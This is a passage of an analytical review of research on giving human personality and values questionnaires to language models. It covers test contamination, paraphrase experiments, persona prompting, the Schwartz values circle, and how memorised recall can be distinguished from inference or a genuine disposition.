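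Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite may have done something like this, since its errors on the BFI-44 were 0.87 and 1.04. Most models did better. The averages for this inventory were 0.41 and 0.37, and 15 of the 21 models had an option-scoring error of 0.25 or less. Llama 3.1 405B did worse than guessing, with an error of 2.25. The cause is more likely to be trouble with the instructions or the answer format than unfamiliarity with the test, because the model identified the items' traits well (0.87).

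### Which results require earlier exposure

Good performance on these tasks shows contamination only if a model could not have done as well without seeing the test. For most of the models, the similarity scores do not meet this condition. Han and colleagues also compared each item with a short definition of its trait, such as agreeableness or power. The definitions scored 0.32 on average and the models' reconstructions 0.31, so the reconstructions were typically no closer to the real items than the definitions were. The models' average was slightly higher than the definitions' for the BFI-44 (0.36 against 0.32) and the SD-3 (0.24 against 0.19), but lower for the PVQ-40 (0.37 against 0.41) and much lower for the MFQ (0.17 against 0.30).

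GPT-5's similarity on the BFI-44 was 0.67. When another model graded its reconstructions from 1 to 6, where 6 means highly similar, they averaged 5.74, while most of the other models averaged below 2. GPT-5 could not work out from a definition of extraversion which statement is number 6 on the list, so it must have stored much of this inventory. It is not clear that it has stored as much of every test. On the MFQ, its similarity was 0.31, almost the same as the definition's.

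Refusals make some of the similarity scores hard to interpret. GPT-5 scored 0.70 on the SD-3 after refusing 69% of the requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 on the MFQ after refusing 97%. If models refuse mainly when they cannot recall an item, scores based on the remaining answers overstate how much of the test they have memorized. The scores can also be too low, because a model may have memorized every item and still get the item numbers wrong.

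The hidden-word task is better evidence of memorisation for the BFI-44 than for the PVQ-40, because so many words could complete "someone who is...". Even a model that had memorised the whole inventory could miss some items, because hiding "talkative" leaves the same sentence as hiding "reserved". GPT-5 still supplied the right word 84% of the time, while the average across models was 34%. The average was higher for the PVQ-40, at 57%, but its items are longer descriptions of a person, and the surrounding text may reveal the hidden word. The task has no guessing baseline, so Han and colleagues suggest the success rate of a model at the 10th percentile of their sample as a rough substitute. That rate was 16% for the BFI-44 and 41% for the PVQ-40, which fits the idea that the PVQ-40's words are easier to guess.

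The models did best at naming an item's trait, but this is also the weakest evidence of contamination. Anyone who knows the words "forgiving" and "agreeableness" can tell that "Has a forgiving nature" is about agreeableness. To test how often meaning alone identifies the trait, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used a sentence encoder, a small program that only turns texts into embeddings, to match each item to the closest definition of a trait or value. The match was correct for 77% to 81% of the items in four standard questionnaires. The encoder's training data may have included some of the items, but this procedure gives it no way to retrieve a scoring key.

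They also rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to make the traits less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They then asked language models whether each item measured a given trait or value. The models' F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.68 for the BFI-44 and from 0.70 to 0.63 for the PVQ-40. The models could not have learned the rewritten items from the published questionnaires, so much of their ability to recognize what an item measures must come from understanding language.

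A model can also deduce part of the scoring key. If it understands "tends to be quiet", it can work out that agreement counts against extraversion, and Han and colleagues told models in their prompts to apply reverse-coding where an item required it. A model can infer the points for each option from the order of the scale. Details of a particular form are harder to deduce. The published MFQ, for instance, scores answers from 0 to 5, but the instructions for option scoring described all scores as positive integers. This mismatch may have contributed to the larger average error on the MFQ (0.70), especially if some models knew the official scale.

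Results from Han and colleagues show that a model can hit a target score on an inventory without remembering the items or their scoring well, and can miss it despite remembering them better. They had expected models that had memorised an inventory and its scoring to be able to hit the target. On the BFI-44, Qwen3-235B supplied 14% of the hidden words and had an option-scoring error of 0.86, yet matched every target exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied 67% of the words and scored every option correctly, but its target-matching error was 0.46. The models with the smallest target-matching errors mostly belong to the GPT-5, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 families, which can work through a problem before answering, so reasoning ability may explain their success better than memory does.

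A low error on this task is also weak evidence that models aim for a particular score in an ordinary test, where nobody names a target. It shows only that they can produce a chosen score when told to. People can likewise fake a personality questionnaire when an experimenter tells them to, but this does not mean that they do so whenever they fill one in.

Han and colleagues suggest that the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 gave stronger results than the MFQ and SD-3 because they had wider exposure. They report that the main papers behind the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 had 12,560 and 7,087 citations, compared with 4,226 for the MFQ and 3,369 for the SD-3. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only four inventories and they also differ in the length and clarity of their items. The effect of model size is mixed. GPT-5 supplied 79% of the hidden words, GPT-5 mini 54% and GPT-5 nano 34%. But Qwen3-235B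 supplied only 18%, compared with 29% for the much smaller Qwen3-14B, and was also worse at naming traits.

The study therefore provides strong evidence that GPT-5 had memorised much of the BFI-44, and weaker evidence that most of the other models had. It also shows that nearly all the models could identify what the items measure, whether from memory or from the items' wording.

### Does the knowledge change ordinary scores?

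Han and colleagues left it to later research to compare what the models knew about the tests with how they answered when taking them normally. One approach is to check whether models that remember more of a questionnaire produce different results on it. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, did this with 37 models playing real Lithuanian employees. The models filled in Lithuanian versions of questionnaires on work performance, engagement and attitudes to change, and the researchers scored how closely the results resembled those of people. They then asked the models to reproduce the items, given either the item's number or the previous item.

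No model reproduced more than 4.7% of the items nearly word for word, and 22 models reproduced none. Across models, the correlation between this rate and human-likeness was −0.04, so memory of the Lithuanian wording cannot explain why some models gave more human-like answers. But the correlation could hardly have been large when every model was so close to zero, and it doesn't show what would happen with a questionnaire that models know well. It also doesn't cover other kinds of knowledge. GLM-5.1 could not reproduce the Lithuanian text of the work performance questionnaire, but in English it correctly described the questionnaire's structure and listed items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė accept that models may have reused content learned from other versions.

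Other researchers change the wording and see whether the scores change. If models relied on stored answers to particular sentences, new sentences about the same trait should give different results. Plisiecki and colleagues measured two tendencies they had found in language models' answers to human questionnaires. One is a willingness to claim distress, loss of control and other things that assistants usually deny. The other is a tendency to claim warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. They used 24 items for each, in three versions: the published item, a paraphrase, and a new item about the same aspect of the trait. For example, the paraphrase of "It doesn't take much to evoke a happy response in me" was "Even little things can make me happy", and the new item was "I often catch myself smiling for no particular reason".

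Across the 41 models, scores on different versions of the same scale correlated 0.84 on average, while scores on different scales correlated only 0.27. Models that scored high on the published items tended to score high on the new ones. This is good evidence that exact wording has little effect on how models compare on these two scales. It is weaker evidence about the level of their scores, because the correlation would be the same if familiar wording raised every model's score by the same amount. Neither scale measures the Big Five traits, and items that do may be far more common in training data. A model that recognised the topic of an item without remembering its wording could also give the same answer to all three versions.

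Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, used a Big Five test, the BFI-44, together with the SD-3. They used a language model to produce 100 paraphrases of every item, which two of the researchers checked and improved. Paraphrasing made answers to an item significantly more variable in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but not in the 19 smaller ones. Larger models would show this pattern if they had stored answers to the published wording. But their answers were also steadier to begin with, so paraphrasing had more room to increase the variation, and four models are too few to support a general claim about size.

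The same researchers rewrote items to suit language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The models' answers varied about as much as before, but the models assigned lower probabilities to them, which suggests less certainty about the new items. The reason may be that the wording was unfamiliar or that the new items differ in meaning, and this result cannot separate the two.

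Song, Choi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a questionnaire's wording affects ordinary results. They gave eight open models the original items and their own rewritten versions, and calculated eta-squared, the share of the variation in item scores that the items' traits account for. It is high when a model answers items on the same trait alike and items on different traits differently. For *K* traits and *N* items, grouping the items at random would give an average eta-squared of (*K* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which is 4/43 = 0.09 for the BFI-44 and 9/39 = 0.23 for the PVQ-40.

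On the BFI-44, eta-squared fell from 0.492 to 0.241 after the rewriting, with a drop in all eight models. So a large part of the apparent structure in the models' Big Five answers depended on how the items were written. On the PVQ-40, eta-squared fell from 0.526 to 0.432, with a drop in five of the eight models, and the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078).

The cause is harder to identify because rewriting both removed the published wording and made the trait less obvious, and either change could have lowered the figure. Some rewritten items may also measure the trait less well. For example, a talkative person doesn't necessarily keep talking long after everyone else has run out of things to say, and people might also answer such items less consistently. Giving both versions to people would help show how much of the drop is specific to language models.

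*Instruction tuning* is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The versions of a model before and after tuning have had much the same opportunity to memorise a published test, because both learned from the same original training text. Song, Choi and colleagues compared four such pairs and found that tuning raised eta-squared on the original PVQ-40 items from 0.417 to 0.613, but hardly changed it on the rewritten items (0.453 to 0.447). Tuning therefore seems to have changed how the models responded to recognisable items, without their needing to learn anything new about the test. However, four pairs is a small sample, and the BFI-44 results showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

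Tuning can also explain a socially desirable profile. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Where they could compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, tuning appeared to shift scores towards socially desirable traits. A model may therefore score high on agreeableness because its developers trained it to be agreeable, whether or not it remembers the test. Tuning may also have taught it to make more use of knowledge it already had, and we can't distinguish these explanations by comparing scores before and after tuning.

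## When the expected results are already in the training data

A model's knowledge of a test weakens the evidence for the test's validity even if nobody can show that the model used it.

### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers support their reading of a score by showing that scores follow a pattern that theory predicts. Extraverted people should report more cheerfulness, for example.
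2. For established human inventories, these patterns are published, so a model's training data probably include many of them.
3. A model that has learned a pattern can reproduce it in its answers without having the trait.

If the premises are true, researchers should expect a model's scores to match the human pattern whether the model has the trait or is recalling the pattern from its training data. The model may still have the trait, but a match is poor evidence for it unless the pattern was unavailable to the model.

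A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the prior odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio gives the odds after the result.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a questionnaire measures a real disposition in a respondent. If it does, the expected pattern will appear with probability 0.90. If it does not, and the respondent has never heard of the pattern, it will appear by luck with probability 0.10. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.10 = 9, so finding the pattern raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%.

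Now suppose a model has learned the pattern and answers to match. Even without the disposition, it will produce the pattern with probability 0.85. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.85 = 1.06, which raises the researcher's probability from 20% to only 21%. The published correlation could be the same in both cases.

### The strongest case for validity

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough defence of personality tests for language models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published an extended version, covering 18 models, in 2025 (St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*).

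The researchers gave each model the IPIP-NEO-300 and the BFI-44. To vary the answers, they put one of 50 short self-descriptions before every item. One begins "I like to garden. I like photography. I love traveling." They combined these with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of explaining the rating scale, which makes 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each item went into a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not shape later ones, as they could with Miotto and colleagues' response memory.

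For convergent validity, the researchers correlated each trait's score on one inventory with its score on the other. Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model, and GPT-4o both averaged 0.90 across the five traits. Where the researchers could compare a model before and after instruction tuning, the difference was enormous:

| Model | Average correlation before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |
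| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The criterion for discriminant validity was that same-trait correlations exceed different-trait correlations by at least 0.40 on average. Flan-PaLM 540B (0.51) and GPT-4o (0.48) met it, while GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.28) and GPT-4o mini (0.38) did not.

They also compared the scores with 11 subscales from four other questionnaires on mood, aggression, values and creativity. In the larger tuned models, these correlations were mostly in the same direction as in people. For instance, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity.

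A model could produce all of these results by answering as the described person would. Some of the 50 descriptions practically state a trait, such as "I'm usually very shy" or "People notice how organized I am". A model given the first will assign low ratings to "I am the life of the party" on one inventory and "is talkative" on the other, so the two extraversion scores will agree. It will also pass the discriminant test if it doesn't infer from shyness that the person is disorganised. It can do this without having memorised either inventory, although having learned which items belong together would help.

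Recall could explain more of the results on the outside measures, because the researchers chose those measures for their published links with the Big Five. But ordinary understanding could be enough to produce these results too. Someone just described as kind and cooperative is unlikely to agree with statements about getting into fights. Serapio-García and colleagues similarly suggest that the abilities behind instruction-following and language comprehension also help models emulate traits. They counted a correlation as a success if it matched or exceeded the human one, whereas Cronbach and Meehl would have been more suspicious of correlations that were too strong.

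The researchers then tried to set the models' traits directly. They collected 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and combined them with words like "a bit" and "extremely" to describe nine levels of each trait. In 11 of the 12 models they tested this way, the prompted level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Between the lowest and highest levels, Flan-PaLM 540B's typical score moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4. The adjectives came from Big Five research, and the researchers had matched them to the traits and facets that the IPIP-NEO measures. A model told that it is extremely talkative can agree that it talks a lot without having a personality. The task resembles the target score matching that Han and colleagues studied, except that adjectives describe the target.

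### What the posts add

Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that they had been validating questionnaires with other questionnaires, so they had four models write social media posts from the same 2,250 descriptions they had used to set the traits. A separate program designed to estimate people's personality from their writing then scored the posts. Averaged over the traits and models, the questionnaire scores correlated 0.67 with the post scores, compared with 0.38 for people.

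This result is the study's hardest to explain as recall of a questionnaire, because a scoring key does not describe how an anxious person writes about their weekend. It also shows that a description affects more than a model's answers on rating scales, which matters to anyone who designs a chatbot's manner.

The correlation between the questionnaire scores and the scores for the posts does not count against the role-play explanation in the same way, because the same description came before both. If a description is the only thing that two measures have in common, the correlation between them should be roughly the product of each one's correlation with the description. The prompted levels had average correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 with the scores for the posts, depending on the model. Taking 0.75 as a middle value and assuming a correlation of 0.90 between the prompted levels and the questionnaire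 scores gives 0.90 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68, almost exactly what the researchers found. The calculation is rough, partly because the reported figures cover different sets of prompts, but it suggests that the descriptions could account for the whole correlation. A better test would compare profiles with the same prompted level to see whether those with higher questionnaire scores also wrote more extraverted posts.

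The comparison with people is also uneven because the models were told to be, for example, extremely neurotic before both the questionnaire and the writing task, and the human participants were not. These extreme descriptions also spread the models' scores widely, which tends to raise correlations.

Every prompt in the study contained a description of a person, so the results are weak evidence of how an assistant behaves when it isn't given a role. According to St John's College, Cambridge, Gregory Serapio-García warned that a chatbot could claim in a questionnaire to be very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks.

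In a partial replication, the results depended heavily on the descriptions used. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the BFI-44 and eight related subscales. They used 150 free-form descriptions of the same kind as before, and 1,000 built from the age, sex, occupation and other details of real people in a BBC survey. With the free-form descriptions, GPT-4 reached a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.70 on all 13 subscales, and its scores correlated roughly as expected with mood, aggression and creativity. With the demographic descriptions, only 4 subscales reached 0.70, and the correlations were much weaker.

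GPT-4 had the same knowledge of personality research in both conditions, so that knowledge alone was not enough to produce the human pattern. The results also do not fit the idea that GPT-4 has a fixed trait. More likely, GPT-4 produces the human pattern only when the prompt contains a cue about how to answer. "Usually very shy" indicates how to answer an extraversion item, while a person's age and occupation indicate very little. Without a cue, GPT-4's answers clustered on the socially desirable side of the scale.

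### Scores that move as instructed

Some researchers treat adherence to a persona prompt as the main evidence of validity. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements. They chose 15 of its scales, including depression, anger and cynicism, and wrote three descriptions for each: one to raise the score weakly, one to raise it strongly and one to lower it. The description meant to lower the depression score included "I am a positive person". They added each description to 100 everyday personas and checked whether the score moved in the intended direction.

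In large instruction-tuned models, it did so in 98% to 100% of cases for the strong descriptions and in 95% to 97% for the lowering ones. The researchers concluded that the MMPI is a valid tool to assess personality traits in large language models.

High accuracy shows only that a model understood the description and that the scale's items are about the same subject. A model with no stable disposition could score perfectly. If a director asked an actor to fill in the MMPI as a depressed character, the depression score would rise, and nobody would treat the result as a finding about the actor. Checking accuracy this way still has some value, because a scale that failed would be useless even for measuring portrayals. Vasiliuk and colleagues themselves write that language models lack intrinsic psychological traits. They present their benchmark as a measure of how well models adopt roles, and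 the validity evidence fits that purpose well.

The study's most useful result for other researchers comes from scales that the MMPI's designers added to catch careless or inconsistent respondents. One of these scales flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" 96% of the time. Another identified models whose answers were too inconsistent to trust. Researchers can use such checks to discard bad data without assuming that the remaining scores reflect traits.

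### Agreement with human data

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, based their case on agreement between models and people. They used the Technology Acceptance Model, a 1989 theory that people adopt a technology when they find it useful and easy to use. Their 13-item questionnaire asked about product recommendations on Amazon, covering usefulness, ease of use and the intention to keep buying there. They ran it 500 times on each of four models and gave it to 248 people.

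To make a model's answers vary, the researchers chose a random item and gave it a random answer. The model then answered the other items one by one, seeing all the earlier answers. This procedure can itself create the correlations the researchers were looking for. If the random answer is strong disagreement that recommendations make shopping "more interesting", a model that continues the text sensibly will also disagree that they make it "more enjoyable". Over 500 runs, answers to the usefulness items will correlate even though the model has no experience of shopping. GPT-4o's answers were more consistent than people's, with alphas of 0.91 to 0.96 on the three scales against 0.83 to 0.86.

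Li and colleagues then estimated how strongly usefulness and ease of use each predict the intention to buy, with the other held constant:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Ease of use | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

They counted this as agreement because every figure is positive and statistically significant. But for people, ease of use mattered about three times as much as usefulness, while for all four models usefulness mattered more. A reader who knew only the theory could have predicted the positive signs, so they are weak evidence. The relative sizes are harder to predict, and the models did not match people on them.

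The many earlier studies of this theory would allow a sharper test. If the models' figures were closer to the published averages than to the figures from the 248 new respondents, that would suggest that the literature had influenced the models' answers.

Li and colleagues wanted to assess "psychological reasoning", which they define partly as the ability to mimic human responses consistently and accurately. A model that has learned how people's attitudes are related has some of that ability, but the same data cannot show that the model has attitudes of its own.

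### The circle of values

Schwartz's theory arranges human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as stimulation and self-direction, have compatible aims, while values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and power, conflict. Researchers have found this circle in samples from around the world by mapping values so that those with more highly correlated scores lie closer together.

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, looked for the circle in six models using a 57-item questionnaire that covers 19 values. They compared the models' maps with one from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Each model answered the questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The others asked the model to answer as someone with a given title and surname, as someone with a given age, gender, occupation and hobby,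 as a character the model had invented, or as a person who holds one particular value (a "value anchor", such as "obeying all rules and laws"). The table shows the distance between each model's map and the human one at a temperature of 0.7. A distance of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Basic | Name | Demographics | Invented character | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
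| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Under the basic prompt, the models' answers either hardly varied or were inconsistent. Rozen and colleagues concluded that language models cannot be treated as individuals with a coherent set of values. With value anchors, all six models came close to the human map.

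The researchers also worked out why. An anchored model gives its highest score to the anchored value, fairly high scores to that value's neighbours and low scores to the values opposite. In most of the models, the scores follow a smooth wave around the circle. A wave of this kind is enough to produce the whole map. Suppose that an anchor at angle *a* gives a value at angle *θ* the score cos(*θ* − *a*), and that the anchors are spread evenly around the circle. The average score of every value is then 0 and its variance is ½. For two values at angles *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, the average product of their scores is ½cos(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂). Dividing by the variance gives

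correlation = cos(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)

With 19 values spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are about 19 degrees apart and would correlate 0.95. Values a quarter of the circle apart would correlate 0, and exact opposites −1. A map drawn from these correlations is a circle.

So to produce this finding, a model only needs to know how a person who cares about one value probably feels about the others. The models supplied this knowledge themselves, because each prompt mentioned only one value. A prompt does not have to name a value, since GPT-4 matched the human map just as well with characters it had invented, and Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic details.

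Rozen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned these relations from the original training text or from later tuning. The training text probably includes Schwartz's own publications, which describe the circle outright, and it includes many stories and arguments about people who care about different things. The models could have learned the relations from either kind of text, and we can't tell which from a good match. In both cases, the circle shows what the models have learned about people.

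In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) found the same circular pattern in seven models, including the much newer Qwen3-235B. Their prompts were more explicit because they used descriptions of the ten values from Schwartz's own research. A model playing someone who values power was told that it valued "social status and prestige, and control or dominance over people and resources". It then answered a questionnaire that Schwartz designed to measure the same ten values, so both the prompt and the test came from his theory.

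They also compared the links between values and behaviour in models and people. They measured behaviour mostly with more questionnaires, on personality, helpfulness and everyday habits, but also with choices about giving to charity. On average, the models' pattern of links correlated 0.59 with the human pattern when the prompt described the value. When the prompt instead contained a completed values questionnaire, from which the model had to infer the person's priorities, the correlation fell to 0.415. Much of the agreement therefore depended on the prompt describing the value.

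### Knowledge that a model may not use

Defenders of these tests can object that a model may know a published pattern without using it, and the evidence supports them. In Serapio-García and colleagues' study, the untuned models had learned from much the same text as their tuned versions, yet the untuned models' scores on the two inventories were unrelated. Petrov and colleagues gave GPT-4 different kinds of persona, but it had access to the same research with each kind.

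The objection changes the size of the likelihood ratio. Return to the invented numbers, and suppose there is only a 30% chance that a model without the disposition answers from its knowledge. Otherwise it produces the pattern by luck, with probability 0.10. The probability of a match without the disposition is then

0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.325

The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.325 = 2.8, which raises the researcher's probability from 20% to 41%. A match is now some evidence, but far weaker than it would be from a respondent who had never heard of the pattern, for whom the probability would rise to 69%.

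Adding more correlations helps less than one might expect. Suppose the researcher finds three predicted patterns instead of one. If each were separate evidence with a ratio of 2.8, together they would give about 21. But a model that answers from its knowledge of the literature will tend to reproduce all three. The combined ratio is

0.90³/(0.30 × 0.85³ + 0.70 × 0.10³) = 3.9

The results on the 11 outside measures in Serapio-García and colleagues' study would be strong evidence against luck, but they do little to rule out the possibility that the model could have produced them all from what it learned in training. To get stronger evidence against that explanation, researchers need to test for patterns the model could not have learned, which is why experiments with new material matter so much.

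### Correlations that come from the wording

Another objection is that many of these correlations follow from what the items mean, so a model could produce them without having a trait or remembering published research. The same is true when people answer, an idea that Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) call the semantic theory of survey response in *Predicting Survey Responses*. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will give the same rating to "Tomorrow is Tuesday", and someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably agree with "I do not want to quit this job".

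They tested the theory with two text-analysis methods much simpler than today's language models. One learned from newspapers, business magazines and press releases which words occur in similar contexts, and the other used a dictionary-like database. The researchers measured how similar in meaning each pair of survey items was, then checked how well this similarity explained the correlations in people's answers. In surveys about leadership, motivation and work, it explained 79% of the variation in the correlations among 1,649 employees of a financial company, 53% among 255 staff of a research agency and 47% among 981 members of the Norwegian armed forces. Part of what looked like a discovery about workplaces could therefore have been predicted from the wording of the questions.

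In a Big Five inventory taken by 5,332 business students, by contrast, the meaning of the items explained only 0.4% of the variation. Arnulf and colleagues had expected a weak relation, because developers of personality tests often choose items that describe varied behaviour and avoid near-synonyms.

Newer methods find more of the human pattern in the wording of the items. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, used a modern embedding model to measure how similar 50 Big Five items were in meaning, and compared the results with the answers of 874,434 people. Items that were closer in meaning tended to get more similar answers, with a correlation of 0.46, so meaning accounted for about a fifth of the variation (0.46² = 0.21). When they grouped the items by meaning alone, the openness group closely resembled the one based on people's answers, but the agreeableness group matched poorly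 and partly merged with extraversion. The method also had trouble with opposites, rating forward- and reverse-keyed items on the same trait about as similar (0.58) as items on different traits (0.57).

The embedding model's training data may include these well-known items, which could contaminate its results. But Yanitski and Westbury also describe a 2025 study by Hommel and Arslan, who trained a model to predict correlations and tested it on new items. Its predictions correlated 0.59 with the real correlations between items and 0.84 with those between whole scales. A model can therefore predict much about how people answer questions that were not in its training data.

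This weakens the claim that human-like correlations must come from recall, but it does not strengthen the case for a trait. A model could also produce the pattern by understanding the items, which makes the pattern even less informative. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) similarly warns that, in human surveys, what researchers can learn from an item's text should not be treated as evidence from respondents.

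The parallel with people also has a limit. The meaning of the survey items can explain why an employee who agrees with "I like to work here" rejects the idea of quitting, but not why this employee likes the job and a colleague does not. The survey is meant to measure that difference, which comes from the employees' lives. In the persona studies, the differences between respondents come from descriptions written by someone else.

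Researchers can learn more from patterns that the wording of the test items does not predict. Yanitski and Westbury cite a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which people's answers about insomnia and physical complaints were correlated even though the items were not similar in meaning, probably because the symptoms occur together in the body. If a model's answers showed the same correlation, its understanding of the items would not explain it. Medical knowledge from the training data still could, so researchers would need to ask what that data contained.

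### When the portrayal is what matters

The remaining objection is that the models are playing roles, but that this is not a problem. Serapio-García and colleagues write of "synthetic" personality throughout, and say they aim to measure traits that people may perceive in a model's output. If a test is meant to measure the character a model portrays, the model's knowledge of how extraverts think and talk is part of the skill being tested and does not contaminate the score.

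This is a good answer for some uses. For example, a company that wants a patient tutor or a convincing opponent for negotiation practice needs to know whether a prompt produces the intended character, and the evidence from questionnaires and posts is directly relevant.

A researcher who wants simulated people also needs the portrayal to be accurate, so reproducing the theory neatly can be a fault. With free-form descriptions, both models that Petrov and colleagues tested produced much stronger correlations among the Big Five traits than real people do, which made the simulated people too consistent, like stock characters. If a model's portrayals draw on published findings, using those portrayals to confirm the findings is circular.

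Evidence about how a model portrays personas is the wrong kind for judging an assistant's character in ordinary use. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) propose in *LLMs Aren't Human* that researchers stop attributing human traits to models and evaluate how they function, with methods designed to find behaviour that is stable and intrinsic to the model. A score from a persona prompt cannot identify such behaviour, because the score changes whenever someone rewrites the persona.

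## Telling recall apart from inference and from a real disposition

A model's answers could match published findings because the model memorized the findings, inferred the answers from a general understanding of people, or answered from its own character. These explanations often predict the same answers to a published test, but they predict different answers to material that was not in the training data.

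### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model strongly agrees that it "is talkative". If the answer comes from *recall*, the model has stored the item, its scoring key or published answers to it, and uses them to choose a reply. If the answer comes from *inference*, the model derives a likely reply from what it has learned about people and language in general, for example that a friendly assistant would probably be chatty. Neither process requires the model to be talkative. If the answer reflects a *disposition*, the model tends to write at length and keep conversations going, and the cause of that tendency also affects its answer.

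| New material | Recall | Inference | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in new words | the answer changes or becomes less consistent | the answer stays the same | the answer stays the same |
| Almost the same words with a new meaning | the old answer persists | the answer follows the new meaning | the answer follows the new meaning |
| New items on the same trait | no consistent pattern | answers fit what the model expects of such a respondent | answers fit the model's own conduct |
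| Unpublished results about people | predictions fail | predictions succeed where general knowledge is a good guide | no prediction |

A disposition makes no prediction about unpublished human results because being talkative gives a model no information about how people differ.

Consistent answers to reworded questions can be evidence against recall, but they cannot establish a disposition, because a model that infers how to answer would also respond consistently. To establish a disposition, researchers have to examine what the model does outside the questionnaire, or change its training and see whether its answers and behavior change together.

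Novelty is also a matter of degree. A model may recognise a paraphrase and reuse its stored answer to the original, and the results of an unpublished survey may repeat a pattern from older surveys.

### Same words, different meaning

Song, Choi and colleagues reworded questionnaire items without changing their meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) instead changed the meaning of moral scenarios while keeping almost all of the wording. They took 30 scenarios from a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios correlated 0.95 with people's, and changed as little as one letter in each. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." now ended in "shave him".

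The researchers randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They gave both versions to four models, ten times each. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The instructions told both people and models that strange words in the scenarios were not errors.

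| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Correlation between the rater's own two sets | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

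People condemned shaming the elder (−2.94) and mildly approved of shaving him (0.48), while GPT-4o mini condemned both (−3.90 and −3.82). In another scenario, a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted" prisoners became one to release "rightfully convicted" prisoners. People's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o mini's hardly changed, from 3.86 to 3.81.

Recall would explain this result, because a model that had stored the ratings of the familiar scenarios would keep using them. But the result could also occur without stored ratings. Schröder and colleagues think that models respond to how similar two texts look rather than to what they mean, and a model that did this would make the same mistake with an unpublished scenario. To separate the two explanations, researchers could write new scenarios and then change a word or two in them. If the models still missed the changes,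 stored ratings could not be the reason.

The evidence is weaker for the two Llama-based models. After correction for multiple comparisons, the correlations between their two sets of ratings did not differ significantly from people's, although a further test found that people and models responded differently to the rewording. People also disagreed more about many of the odd new scenarios, which moves their average ratings towards the middle of the scale and makes the human change look larger. All four models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may detect such changes more often.

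### Predicting unpublished results

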